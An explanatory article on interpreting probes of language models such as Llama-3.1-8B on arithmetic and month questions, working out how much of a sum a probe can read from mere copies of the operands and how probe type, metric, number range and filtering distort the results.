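# Telling a Computed Sum from Its Operands When Probing Language Models on Arithmetic and Calendar Questions

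## What does a probe for a sum measure, and what else could it be reading?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds as it processes an input. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its internal activity, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some quantity from the recording. If the probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, the recording carries information about that quantity. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to studies from 2015 that looked for grammatical and semantic properties in word vectors. Researchers have since used probes to test whether a language model computes a sum internally before it writes anything.

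On arithmetic questions, a probe that outputs the right sum may be reading a sum that the model computed, or it may be reading the two numbers and adding them itself. Both are possible because the sum depends only on the numbers in the question, which the model receives at the start.

Take the question "What month is six months after August?", which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, put to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download. With the months numbered from January = 1 to December = 12, a researcher could train a probe for any of four quantities:

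- the offset, 6, which the prompt gives as a word;
- the prompt month, 8, which the prompt gives as the name August;
- the running sum, 6 + 8 = 14, which appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer;
- the answer month, February or 2, which is 14 less the 12 months of a full year.

The offset and the prompt month are the operands, or inputs to the calculation. The running sum is distinct from the answer month, since different sums can give the same month. For example, "two months after January" has a running sum of 3 and "three months after December" has a running sum of 15, but the answer to both is March.

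A model can answer that six months after August is February without computing 8 + 6 = 14. A person might count through the names of the months, or picture them on a clock face and look opposite August, and a model might have memorised the answer. Finding 14 inside the model would therefore be evidence about its method. Feucht and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.1-8B does compute the sum, based on experiments that go well beyond a probe.

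### Tokens, layers and states

A program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are often whole words or single digits. The language model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part (usually called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector already there. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called the state, written **h** below. Papers also call it the hidden state or the residual stream.

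Most studies probe the model's state at the last token of the prompt. A language model predicts each token from the state at the position just before it, so anything the model has computed must reach the last prompt token to affect the first token of the answer. In a bare sum such as "327+471=", that token is the equals sign, where Sun, Stolfo and Sachan placed their probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025).

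Experiments also support looking for the sum at the last token, in the middle-to-late layers. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) transferred activations between pairs of questions and measured how much each part of the model changed the output. Some pairs had different results, while others had different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The middle-to-late MLPs at the last token had a large effect when the result changed and a much smaller one when it stayed the same, as expected if they carry the result. The early layers at the operand tokens had a large effect in both cases.

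*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work on arithmetic as finding that models copy the relevant information to the token before the result, where later MLPs do the calculation. That last token is then the best place to look for the sum, but it has the drawback of also holding information about the operands.

### How a researcher trains and scores a probe

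To build a probe for the running sum, a researcher runs the unmodified model on prompts with known sums and saves its state at a chosen token and layer. The researcher then fits the probe on some of the prompts and tests it on the rest. In a typical setup, *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) uses 4,500 additions for training and 500 for testing, and fits a separate linear probe for each digit of the result at each layer.

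What counts as a new prompt varies. Feucht and colleagues combine twelve months with offsets from one to twenty-four, which makes 288 prompts. If a researcher held out "six months after August" from that set, August would still occur in 23 other prompts and "six" in 11, so only the combination would be new. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, sets a harder test by holding out whole templates, so the probe is evaluated on kinds of word problem that were not in its training data.

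Probes can read several quantities from one state. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reads the correct digit, the model's predicted digit, the incoming carry and the raw sum from the same vectors. Some combinations of target and position are uninformative, however. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns against predicting a result digit from a token that already contains it, since the probe would only read back what the model had written.

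A probe's score doesn't mean much on its own. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. For a sum, the obvious comparison is the operand-only baseline, the score of the same probe when it receives encodings of the operands instead of the model's state.

### Four kinds of probe

Linear regression is the simplest. It multiplies each entry of the state by a weight and adds the products to a constant:

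$$\hat{s} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + c$$

Training picks the weights **w** and the constant *c* that minimise the squared error, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe outputs a single number, which for the August question might be 13.8 if the probe is good, and this rounds to 14.

A softmax classifier, also known as multi-class logistic regression, treats every possible sum as a separate category. It has one set of weights per candidate *k* and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

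$$p_k = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{h}+c_k}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{h}+c_j}}$$

The probe outputs the most probable candidate, here the category "14". In the 288 month prompts, the sums run from 2 to 36, so there are 35 candidates. The formula does not encode that 14 lies between 13 and 15, so the probe has to learn each sum separately from examples. It cannot learn 2 or 36 if the only prompt with that sum is in the test set.

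A circular probe, or Fourier probe, looks for a number as a position on a circle. For a chosen period *T*, Feucht and colleagues train two linear readouts, one to match the sine and the other the cosine of the sum's angle:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\sin}\cdot\mathbf{h}+c_{\sin}\approx\sin\frac{2\pi s}{T},\qquad \mathbf{w}_{\cos}\cdot\mathbf{h}+c_{\cos}\approx\cos\frac{2\pi s}{T}$$

With *T* = 10, the sum 14 goes around the circle 1.4 times, so the probe should output about 0.59 and −0.81. The numbers 4, 24 and 34 land on the same point. Sun and colleagues convert the angle directly into a digit, which here would be 4, the units digit of 14. Recovering 14 itself requires a longer period, such as 100. The period also determines which quantities the probe can tell apart. On a circle of period 12, the running sum 14 and the answer month 2 land on the same point, so even a perfectly accurate probe can't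 distinguish them. Engels and colleagues use circles of period 12 and 7 but fit them to the month or weekday named in the prompt, so a well-formed circle may represent an operand rather than the sum.

A small neural network puts an extra step between the state and the scores:

$$\text{scores} = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{c}_1)+\mathbf{c}_2$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations of features that a weighted sum cannot capture. Sun and colleagues give their probe 512 intermediate units. The output is again the highest-scoring candidate, "14". However, *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that a larger probe may learn the task itself, in which case a high score reflects the probe's abilities more than the contents of the state.

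The result can depend on the kind of probe. Sun and colleagues trained all four kinds on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to predict the first digit of the sum the model was about to write. Linear regression performed poorly at every layer, while the other three reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers.

### Copied, mixed, computed, used

It might seem safest to use only simple probes, on the grounds that they are too weak to do arithmetic. For sums this fails, because addition is about the simplest thing a linear probe can do. Suppose the state holds the offset as a multiple of one direction **u** and the prompt month as a multiple of another direction **v**:

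$$\mathbf{h} = 6\,\mathbf{u} + 8\,\mathbf{v}$$

As long as **u** and **v** point in different directions, some weight vector **w** satisfies **w**·**u** = **w**·**v** = 1, and linear regression with those weights outputs 6 + 8 = 14. The probe then gives the correct sum on every prompt, even though the model hasn't added the operands.

That is the case of copying. More generally, the state is an additive operand code if the part that varies with the question has the form *f*(*n*) + *g*(*m*), where *n* is the offset and *m* is the prompt month, and nothing in it depends on the two jointly. Such a state holds only what the prompt supplied.

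A state can also hold a mixture, a part *q*(*n*, *m*) that depends on both operands together but isn't specific to addition. For example, the model might assign an arbitrary vector to every pair, so that six-and-August has no more in common with seven-and-July than with any other pair. A classifier trained on all the pairs, in other wordings, can still learn to label both "14". It could learn the difference or the product just as easily. Shalev Merin points out that a code of the operand pair makes every function of the pair readable, so a readable sum doesn't show that the model singled out the sum.

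The state holds a computed sum if part of it depends on the operands only through their total. That part would be the same for six months after August, seven months after July and two months after December, since each adds up to 14. It should also depend on the operation, so it should change when the question asks for a month *before* August. The same state can contain copies of the operands, mixtures of them and their sum, because each layer adds to what is already there, and a probe for 14 can use any of these.

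Sun and colleagues trained probes that recovered the first digit of the correct sum with more than 90% accuracy, even though the model's own answer was wrong in about half the problems. They therefore asked whether the probes were reading the sum from the model or computing it themselves. They looked at layer 5, where small neural networks could read the operands' digits with accuracies from 88% to 100%, and found that probes for the sum did badly there. They reasoned that a probe able to add should succeed wherever the operands are available, so the probes' success at later layers must depend partly on the model's own computation. This is reasonable evidence, but the model may encode the operands differently from layer to layer, and a probe trained on 560 problems might manage to add from a late encoding and not from an early one. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the probes refine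 partial and noisy information about the result.

A probe can detect a quantity that the model does not use. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method, because the probe and the model are trained separately, and a probe's success shows that the state correlates with a property but does not guarantee that the property plays any role in the model's predictions. Shalev Merin gives an example from outside arithmetic, in which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which never name the country. At the last token, a simple readout identified the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on. Yet replacing the entire state there with the state from a prompt about another country did not change the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20. The same replacement at the city's own token, in layers 4 to 12,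 switched the answer to the other country's capital in more than 80% of prompts.

Showing that a model uses a number also doesn't show that the model computed it. A model that answers correctly has to use its operands somewhere, so an intervention that changes the answer may have acted on a copy of an operand. A model may also compute a sum and never use it. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its August experiments, displays the model's activations with 6, 8 and 14 in their places on several circles. Goodfire describes the display as only "correlational evidence" and relies on interventions for the rest.

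### Why the difference matters for silent reasoning

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) distinguishes explicit reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps (a "chain of thought"), from implicit reasoning, in which it carries out those steps in its activations and writes only the answer. Much of the evidence about implicit reasoning comes from probes. For instance, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) bases its thesis partly on the finding that hidden states carry information about intermediate and future answers before the text spells out the reasoning. It also cites experiments that intervene on the model.

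In the August question, a computed 14 just before the answer would be an intermediate step that the model didn't write out. Copies of "six" and "August" at the same position would show only that the model had encoded the question. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning would want to know which of these a probe had found.

Shalev Merin re-examines a finding by Kudo and colleagues (2026) whose interpretation is in doubt. They gave models two-step problems and concluded that the models work out the intermediate result only while writing the chain of thought. Part of their evidence was a probe that read this result with 51% accuracy before the chain began and 95% to 100% accuracy within it. They counted 51% as a failure because they had set the threshold for success at 90%. But 51% is well above guessing, and the accuracy alone doesn't show what the probe is reading. The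 model may have already formed the intermediate result faintly, in which case the conclusion is too strong. The probe could equally be reading the operands, copied or mixed, in which case its accuracy is not evidence of early reasoning.

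## How much of the sum can be recovered from the operands alone?

If a language model copied "six" and "August" to the last token of the prompt and did nothing more with them, a probe trained there could still score well on some targets. The score depends on the target, the kind of probe and the scoring rule, and one can calculate it without running a model.

In this scenario the state is an additive operand code, *f*(*n*) + *g*(*m*), with *n* the offset and *m* the prompt month. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the state's entries, so its output splits in the same way:

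$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+c=\alpha(n)+\beta(m)+c$$

Here α(*n*) = **w**·*f*(*n*) depends only on the offset, and β(*m*) = **w**·*g*(*m*) depends only on the prompt month. A one-hot code gives each offset and each month its own entry, which is one when that offset or month occurs and zero otherwise. The probe's weights can then give α and β any values, so, as Shalev Merin points out, a linear probe can do no better on any other additive code. Shalev Merin calls the one-hot score the "copy ceiling". A real copy of the operands may score lower because it may not allow every value of α and β.

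So for any target, we only need to find how closely a function of the offset plus a function of the prompt month can match it.

### Running sums, carries and leading digits

The running sum *n* + *m* already has the form α(*n*) + β(*m*), so linear regression can compute it exactly from copies of the operands, even for combinations missing from its training data. It can also compute their difference exactly, with α(*n*) = *n* and β(*m*) = −*m*.

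A softmax classifier needs a separate score for each candidate sum *s*. This one works:

$$z_s = s\,(n+m)-\frac{s^2}{2}=\frac{(n+m)^2}{2}-\frac{\bigl(s-(n+m)\bigr)^2}{2}$$

In the left-hand form, the score is linear in the operands, with weight *s* on each. In the right-hand form, the first term is the same for every candidate and the second lowers the score of any candidate that differs from the sum, so *s* = *n* + *m* always scores highest. For six months after August, the candidates 13, 14 and 15 score 97.5, 98 and 97.5. These scores give 14 a probability of only about 40%, but multiplying all the weights and constants by ten raises it to about 99%. Cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, can therefore get as close to zero as the penalty on large weights allows.

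The same construction works for labels other than the sum. Each candidate's score is a linear function of *n* + *m*, so each candidate can score highest over at most one continuous range of the sum. A softmax probe can therefore assign any labels to successive ranges, provided that no label is needed for two separate ranges.

A linear probe can recover some results of a calculation from copies of the operands, even if the model hasn't done the calculation. For two digits *a* and *b*, the score *a* + *b* − 9.5 is positive exactly when they produce a carry. For months, *n* + *m* − 12.5 is positive exactly when the sum wraps around. A probe can also recover the leading digit of a sum if all the sums have the same number of digits, because the 300s, the 400s and so on follow one another in order. Two of the quantities that *The Shape of Addition* reads from its vectors, the incoming carry and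 the raw sum, belong to this group.

A regression probe can look good with even less. Researchers usually score regression by *R*², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. The variance of *N* consecutive integers is (*N*² − 1)/12, which is 47.9 for offsets from 1 to 24 and 11.9 for the twelve months. The offset alone therefore accounts for 47.9/59.8, or 80%, of the variance of the running sum. A probe that recovered only the offset would have an *R*² of 0.80 but, after rounding, would give the right sum in only one prompt out of twelve.

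The contrast is sharper if the state encodes the month only partly. Engels and colleagues found that models place the months on a circle. If the state held the month only as a point on that circle, linear regression could explain 63% of the variance in the month's number, because the numbers rise steadily through the year while a circle returns to its start. If the state also held the offset exactly, regression could recover the running sum with an *R*² of 0.93 and a typical error of about two.

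Wide number ranges inflate *R*² further. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained regression probes on LLaMA-2 and Mistral models to predict the base-2 logarithm of two- to ten-digit numbers in addition problems. Correlation and *R*² were high at all layers, but fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number. A rough calculation shows that number length alone can produce a high *R*² on this scale. If the two numbers in each problem have the same number of digits, and every length from two to ten is equally common, a probe using only this length would explain about 99.6% of the variance in the logarithm of the sum but come within 1% of the sum only about one time in fifty.

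### The answer month: chance in one metric, 75% in another

The answer month is a different kind of target because its labels repeat as the running sum increases. The two running sums that give March are 3 and 15, and the sums between them give the other eleven months.

A cycle of length two shows the difficulty in its simplest form. Suppose a probe should give a high score when *n* + *m* is even and a low one when it is odd. For any additive score,

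$$[\alpha(\text{odd})+\beta(\text{odd})]+[\alpha(\text{even})+\beta(\text{even})]=[\alpha(\text{odd})+\beta(\text{even})]+[\alpha(\text{even})+\beta(\text{odd})]$$

The left side adds the probe's scores for the two cases with an even sum, and the right side adds its scores for the two with an odd sum. These totals are always equal, so the probe cannot score both even cases above both odd ones.

For the year, take the full grid of twelve months and offsets from 1 to 12, which has 144 cells. A softmax probe on an additive code gives each answer month *k* a score of the form *z*ₖ = αₖ(*n*) + βₖ(*m*), with the constant absorbed into either term. If *r* is the right answer in a cell, the cell's contribution to the cross-entropy is

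$$-\ln p_r=\ln\sum_{k=1}^{12}e^{z_k}-z_r\;\ge\;\ln 12+\frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12}z_k-z_r$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents.

Now average over the grid. Hold the offset fixed and let the prompt month run through the year: the right answer takes each of the twelve values exactly once. The average of αᵣ(*n*) over those cells is therefore the plain average of αₖ(*n*) over all answers *k*. Holding the prompt month fixed gives the same result for β. Over the whole grid, then, the right answer's score is on average no higher than the score of an answer picked at random, the last two terms of the inequality cancel, and

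$$\text{cross-entropy}\;\ge\;\ln 12\approx 2.485$$

That is the cross-entropy of a probe that gives every month a probability of one twelfth regardless of the state. No additive code or choice of weights can give a lower cross-entropy.

The proof requires only that every answer occur equally often for each offset and for each prompt month, so it also covers offsets from 1 to 24, full grids of weekdays or hours, and the units digit of *a* + *b* when both units digits run from 0 to 9. For the units digit, Shalev Merin measured a copy ceiling of 0.10 in bare additions, which is chance for ten digits.

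Accuracy gives a very different impression. Accuracy counts only whether the right answer has the highest score, and a linear readout of the running sum can achieve that in most of the grid. Take the twelve sums from 7 to 18 as candidates, with the scores from the previous section, and label each with its answer month, so that 7 stands for July and 14 for February. The probe is then right whenever the running sum lies between 7 and 18. A sum *s* up to 13 occurs in *s* − 1 cells of the grid and a larger one in 25 − *s*, which makes

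$$6+7+8+9+10+11+12+11+10+9+8+7=108$$

correct cells out of 144. That is 75%, against 8.3% by chance.

No other linear readout of the running sum improves on this. A linear readout can assign each answer month only one unbroken range of sums, so it must either miss one of the month's two sums or also assign that month all the sums between them, which belong to other months. A probe that used a less obvious function of each operand might do better, so 75% is a lower bound on the best accuracy additive codes permit. The corresponding figure for weekdays with offsets from 1 to 7 is 37 cells out of 49, or 75.5% against 14.3% by chance. For months with offsets up to 24, the best twelve sums occur in 12 cells each, and the score falls to 144 out of 288, or 50%.

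The two results are compatible because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. For two months after January, the running sum is 3, which is below all the candidates, and the probe wrongly picks July. The correct answer, March, appears only under the label for 15, which the probe gives a probability of about *e*⁻⁶⁴. Mistakes like this raise the cross-entropy over the whole grid to about 17.6. Shrinking the weights would reduce it towards 2.485, but never below.

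A softmax probe trained in the usual way minimises cross-entropy, so on the full grid it would learn to ignore an additive code and score near chance. A probe with another training objective could reach 75%. A researcher could reach 100% by fitting a regression to the running sum, rounding its output and subtracting 12 where necessary. The researcher's script then does the wrapping, so the regression needs only copies of the operands.

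### Fourier features

A circular probe predicts the sine and cosine of the sum's angle on a circle of period *T*. These functions do not split into a part for each operand, because the angle of a sum involves products:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

How much of a product an additive code can imitate depends on the range of the operands. It helps to write a point on the circle as a complex number, whose real part is the cosine and whose imaginary part is the sine. Let *u* = *e*^(2πi*n*/*T*) be the point for the offset and *v* = *e*^(2πi*m*/*T*) the point for the prompt month. The point for the running sum is then *uv*. On a full grid the two operands vary independently, and the additive prediction with the smallest squared error is

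$$\hat z=\bar v\,u+\bar u\,v-\bar u\,\bar v$$

where a bar denotes the average over the operand's range. Write *A* for the squared length of the average of *u* and *B* for that of *v*. The variance of *uv*, sine and cosine together, is 1 − *AB*. The first term of the prediction has variance *B*(1 − *A*), the second has *A*(1 − *B*), and the third is a constant. The share of the variance that an additive code can explain is therefore

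$$R^2=\frac{A+B-2AB}{1-AB}$$

For *N* consecutive integers, the length of the average point (whose square is *A* or *B*) is

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi N/T)}{N\sin(\pi/T)}\right|$$

The length is zero if the numbers go round the circle a whole number of times, because their points cancel, and close to one if they cover only a short arc.

The next table applies the formula to the number ranges that Feucht and colleagues used and adds a row for month offsets within a single year. "Own cycle" means a period of 12 for months, 7 for weekdays and 24 for hours.

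| Task and range | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 | Own cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Months, offsets 1–24 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–14 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Hours, offsets 1–48 | 0 | <0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Addition, both numbers 1–100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

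At long periods, probe results on the month and weekday questions can hardly distinguish a computed sum from copies of the operands. The twelve months cover little more than a tenth of a circle of period 100, and sine and cosine are close to straight lines over an arc that short. A straight line in *n* + *m* is a term in *n* plus a term in *m*, which copies can supply. Copies alone could therefore give a probe an *R*² of 0.95 on the period-100 feature of the month sums, but they would fall far short of that score at period 10.

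For plain addition with both numbers from 1 to 100, all six periods divide 100, so each operand's range covers a whole number of cycles at every period. Additive codes therefore explain none of the sum's position on the circle for any of these periods. Feucht and colleagues trained their Fourier probes on this grid, so additive codes cannot explain any success there.

The formula also helps in reading a related model of addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe each number from 0 to 99 as a point on a "generalized helix", which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. They model the state at the last token of an addition prompt as

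$$\text{helix}(a)+\text{helix}(b)+\text{helix}(a+b)$$

The first two terms form an additive operand code. They already contain the linear part of the third term, because a linear function of *a* + *b* is a linear function of *a* plus one of *b*. None of the third term's circular part is in them, because the numbers from 0 to 99 complete whole turns at all four periods. Any evidence for the sum beyond the operand copies must therefore come from the circular part of helix(*a* + *b*).

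### Probes that can add, and the limits of information

All the ceilings so far apply to linear probes. A small neural network on the same additive code has no such ceiling, because it can do the wrapping itself. Three intermediate units are enough for the 12-by-12 grid. Writing *s* for *n* + *m*, which the first layer gets by linear readout, let

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-12)+12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-13)$$

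When *s* is at most 12, the last two terms are zero and *y* = *s*. From 13 onwards they add up to −12, so 14 becomes 14 − 24 + 12 = 2, which is February. The output layer then scores each month *k* as *ky* − *k*²/2 and gets all 144 cells right. Two more units handle the second wrap-around, for offsets up to 24.

Researchers' probes are often much larger than this, such as the one with 256 intermediate units that Zhu and colleagues used. A network of that size is large enough to represent the solution, but it may not find it in training, particularly from a few hundred examples. Zhu and colleagues found no clear advantage for their networks over linear probes and concluded that models encode the values of numbers linearly, or nearly so. That inference is reasonable for the operands but weaker for the sum. A linear probe can compute the sum by adding linear copies of the operands, and its score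 has little room for improvement when it depends mostly on the length of the numbers.

Information theory gives a general account of why strong probes run into this problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, propose to treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state **h** reduces uncertainty about the target *s*:

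$$I(s;\mathbf{h})=H(s)-H(s\mid\mathbf{h})$$

*H*(*s*) is the entropy of the target, its uncertainty before the state is known, and *H*(*s* | **h**) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's cross-entropy can't fall below *H*(*s* | **h**), so subtracting it from *H*(*s*) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always choose the strongest probe available, against the common advice to keep probes simple. In their framework there is "no difference" between a probe that learns the task and a state that encodes the answer.

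Applied to sums, this framework gives the same verdict whatever the model has done. The sum is a fixed function of the operands, so once both are known no uncertainty about it remains. If the state retains both operands in any recoverable form, then *H*(*s* | **h**) = 0 and

$$I(s;\mathbf{h})=H(s)$$

Across the 288 month prompts, that comes to 4.94 bits for the running sum and 3.58 bits for the answer month. The state holds all of this information before the model has added anything, and addition could not increase it. Pimentel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Google's language model BERT, showing that its representation of a whole sentence carries exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They rely on the data-processing inequality, which says that processing cannot create information.

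Subtracting a baseline from the mutual information still does not show whether a model computed a sum. Pimentel and colleagues define the "gain" of a representation as its mutual information with the target minus that of a control, such as the identity of the word without its context. If the control consists of the operands, the gain for a sum is zero whether or not the model computed it. Any measured difference between a state and its operands must therefore come from how easily a particular probe can extract the sum from each.

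Their own experiments contain a hint of this. In theory the gain can never be negative, but their estimate for parts of speech was below zero in six of eleven languages when they compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector. They attribute the negative values to the difficulty of fitting probes with limited data. They suggest that future work focus on making "ease of extraction" precise, but they do not attempt it themselves.

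An additive code contains all 3.58 bits of information about the answer month. A linear softmax probe extracts none of them from the complete grid, but a network with three intermediate units can extract them all. The simplicity of a probe therefore matters here, though not in the way the usual advice suggests, because a linear probe can add the operands but can't wrap the total from December back to January.

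Controls that use random labels don't distinguish a stored sum from stored copies of its operands. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends scoring probes against a control rather than by cross-entropy alone, and shows that controlling the targets is equivalent to controlling the representations if the control is randomised. The operand-only baseline isn't randomised, since it keeps the operands intact. A probe that adds copies of the operands would do badly on random labels and perfectly on the running sum, so comparing the two tasks would wrongly suggest that the state held the sum.

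### Choosing the target, the metric and the number range

To test whether the model formed 14, a researcher would naturally probe for the running sum, but as a plain number it is the easiest target to assemble from copies of the operands. The answer month is much harder to assemble, but finding it does not show that the model computed 14 first. Probing for the running sum on a circle with a short Fourier period avoids both problems. On a circle of period 10, the running sum 14 lies at 4 and the answer month at 2, and an additive code explains only 4% of the variance for months with offsets up to 24. Period 5 works about as well.

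Period 2 is less useful than its zero in the table suggests. Since 12 and 24 are even, the running sum and the answer always have the same parity in month and hour questions. The operands' difference also has the same parity as their sum, so a state that held *n* − *m* would also pass the test. Shalev Merin scores some sums modulo 5 to keep other combinations of the operands from sharing the target's parity.

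It is safest to calculate the operand-only baseline with the same probe and metric as the main result. Chance is a fair baseline for cross-entropy on a full grid of answer months, but it would be misleading for accuracy, where a probe on copies of the operands might reach 75%, and for the *R*² of a running sum, where the offset alone can produce 0.80.

The zeros in these calculations also depend on the operands covering their full ranges. If the offsets stopped at six, an additive code would explain 41% of the variance at period 12 instead of none, because the offsets would cover only half the circle. Dropping the prompts that the model gets wrong has a similar effect. With offsets up to 12, Feucht and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B answers 118 of the 144 month questions correctly (82%), and that its mistakes all involve a wrap-around. The 66 questions without a wrap-around, where the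 answer month is the running sum, make up 46% of the full grid but 56% of the correct answers, so a probe that never wrapped would score ten points higher after the filtering.

Holding out combinations of operands creates the opposite distortion. August is the only month that gives February when the offset is six. If "six months after August" is held out for testing, the training data contain no case in which six leads to February, and a softmax probe on one-hot operands learns to give that answer a probability near zero. The operand-only baseline then falls below chance on the held-out prompts, which exaggerates the model's lead over it. A researcher can avoid this by keeping every combination in the training data and holding out wordings instead. But a probe that has seen every pair can succeed by recognising pairs, so its success no longer distinguishes a computed sum from an arbitrary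 mixture of the operands.

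## When does the right month or number come straight from the prompt?

The operand-only baseline averages over many questions. In a single question, the answer can be confused with an operand more directly, because the answer is sometimes a word or number already in the prompt. For example, twelve months after August is August, so a state that reads as "August" at the end of that question may hold the answer or just the month from the prompt.

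### Coincidences in the grid of month questions

Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 288 month questions with offsets from one to twenty-four. In many of these questions, two quantities that a probe should distinguish are equal.

| Coincidence | Where it occurs | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer month is the prompt month | Offsets 12 and 24 | 24 | 8.3% |
| Answer month's number is the offset | December, offsets 1–12 | 12 | 4.2% |
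| Running sum is the answer month's number | Sums up to 12 | 66 | 22.9% |
| Sum and offset share a units digit | October | 24 | 8.3% |
| Sum and prompt month share a units digit | Offsets 10 and 20 | 24 | 8.3% |
| "After" and "before" give the same answer | Offsets 6, 12, 18 and 24 | 48 | 16.7% |

The answer is the same month as the one in the prompt when the offset is a whole number of years, which happens at two offsets for each of the twelve months. The answer's number equals the offset only when the prompt month is December and the offset is at most 12. For example, three months after December is March, month 3. December works because it is month 12, and adding 12 makes no difference once the sum has wrapped around. The offset can't exceed 12 because no month has a higher number.

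The running sum equals the answer's number when there is no wrap-around, which is true for 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 pairs of operands. October is month 10, so adding it to an offset doesn't change the offset's units digit. For example, the running sum for six months after October is 16, which also ends in 6. Similarly, adding an offset of ten or twenty doesn't change the units digit of the prompt month's number.

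A few prompts, such as twelve months after December, fall into two of the first five rows. Together those rows cover 140 prompts, and the other 148 have none of the five coincidences.

Most of these coincidences hardly affect an average over the full grid. A probe that always repeated the prompt month would be right on 8.3% of prompts, which is chance for twelve months. A probe that never wrapped would be right on 23%, so the third row can inflate a score. The others can mislead a researcher who picks a single example or works with a small set.

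On a circle of period 10, the running sum of every October question lies at the same point as its offset. A plot of October prompts would therefore look like a well-formed circle for the sum even if the state held only the offset. At period 5, the sum also coincides with an operand for May and for offsets of five and fifteen, which raises the number of such prompts from 46 to 88.

The last row of the table affects the August question, because six months after August and six months before it are both February. A researcher could use that pair to check whether a state distinguishes the sum 14 from the difference 2, but not whether a code for the answer month depends on the direction of counting.

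Offsets of one and thirteen also call for some caution, since a model can answer those 24 prompts by reciting the next month. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, continues lists of numbers and months. One of its attention heads (the parallel units within a layer's attention part) makes the next number in a sequence a more likely output. When they gave this head the word "August" and translated its output into vocabulary tokens, the top three were "ighth", "eighth" and "ninth". GPT-2 Small is far smaller than Llama-3.1-8B and may work differently, but the example shows that a number absent from the prompt can still come from a single word in it. If a state reads as "ninth" at the end of "one month after August", the model may have got there from "August" alone, without adding.

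### How far should the offsets run?

With offsets up to 24, the offset alone accounts for about 80% of the variance of the running sum. If the offsets stop at 12, both operands have the same variance and the share is 50%. In general, when the offsets cover *k* full cycles, the offset's share is close to

$$\frac{k^2}{k^2+1}$$

so a third year of offsets would bring it to 90%. Feucht and colleagues used two cycles for weekdays and hours as well, and the share is about 80% there too.

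One drawback of a shorter range is that the running sum and the answer's number agree much more often. With offsets up to 12, this happens because prompts without a wrap-around make up 46% of the grid instead of 23%.

Offsets from 13 to 24 avoid both problems. Each operand then takes twelve consecutive values, the offset's share is 50%, and every sum wraps around. Only 34 of the 144 prompts still have one of the first five coincidences. But Feucht and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B answers only 48.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 81.9% for offsets up to 12.

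### Keeping only the questions the model gets right

Many studies discard the questions that the model answers wrongly, which is sensible because it is hard to study how a model does something on prompts where it fails. But the failures are not spread evenly across the questions. The next table lists the accuracies that Feucht and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B and adds the share of small sums before and after filtering.

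| Questions | Accuracy, sum within one cycle | Accuracy, larger sum | Small sums among all prompts | Small sums among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% | 23% | 35% |
| Weekdays (Monday = 1) | 95.2% | 64.9% | 21% | 29% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% | 26% | 37% |

On the month prompts, the model correctly answers all 66 that don't wrap around and 122 of the 222 that do. The filter therefore leaves 188 prompts, of which 66, or 35%, have a running sum equal to the answer's number. A probe that never wrapped would score 12 points higher on the filtered set than on the full one.

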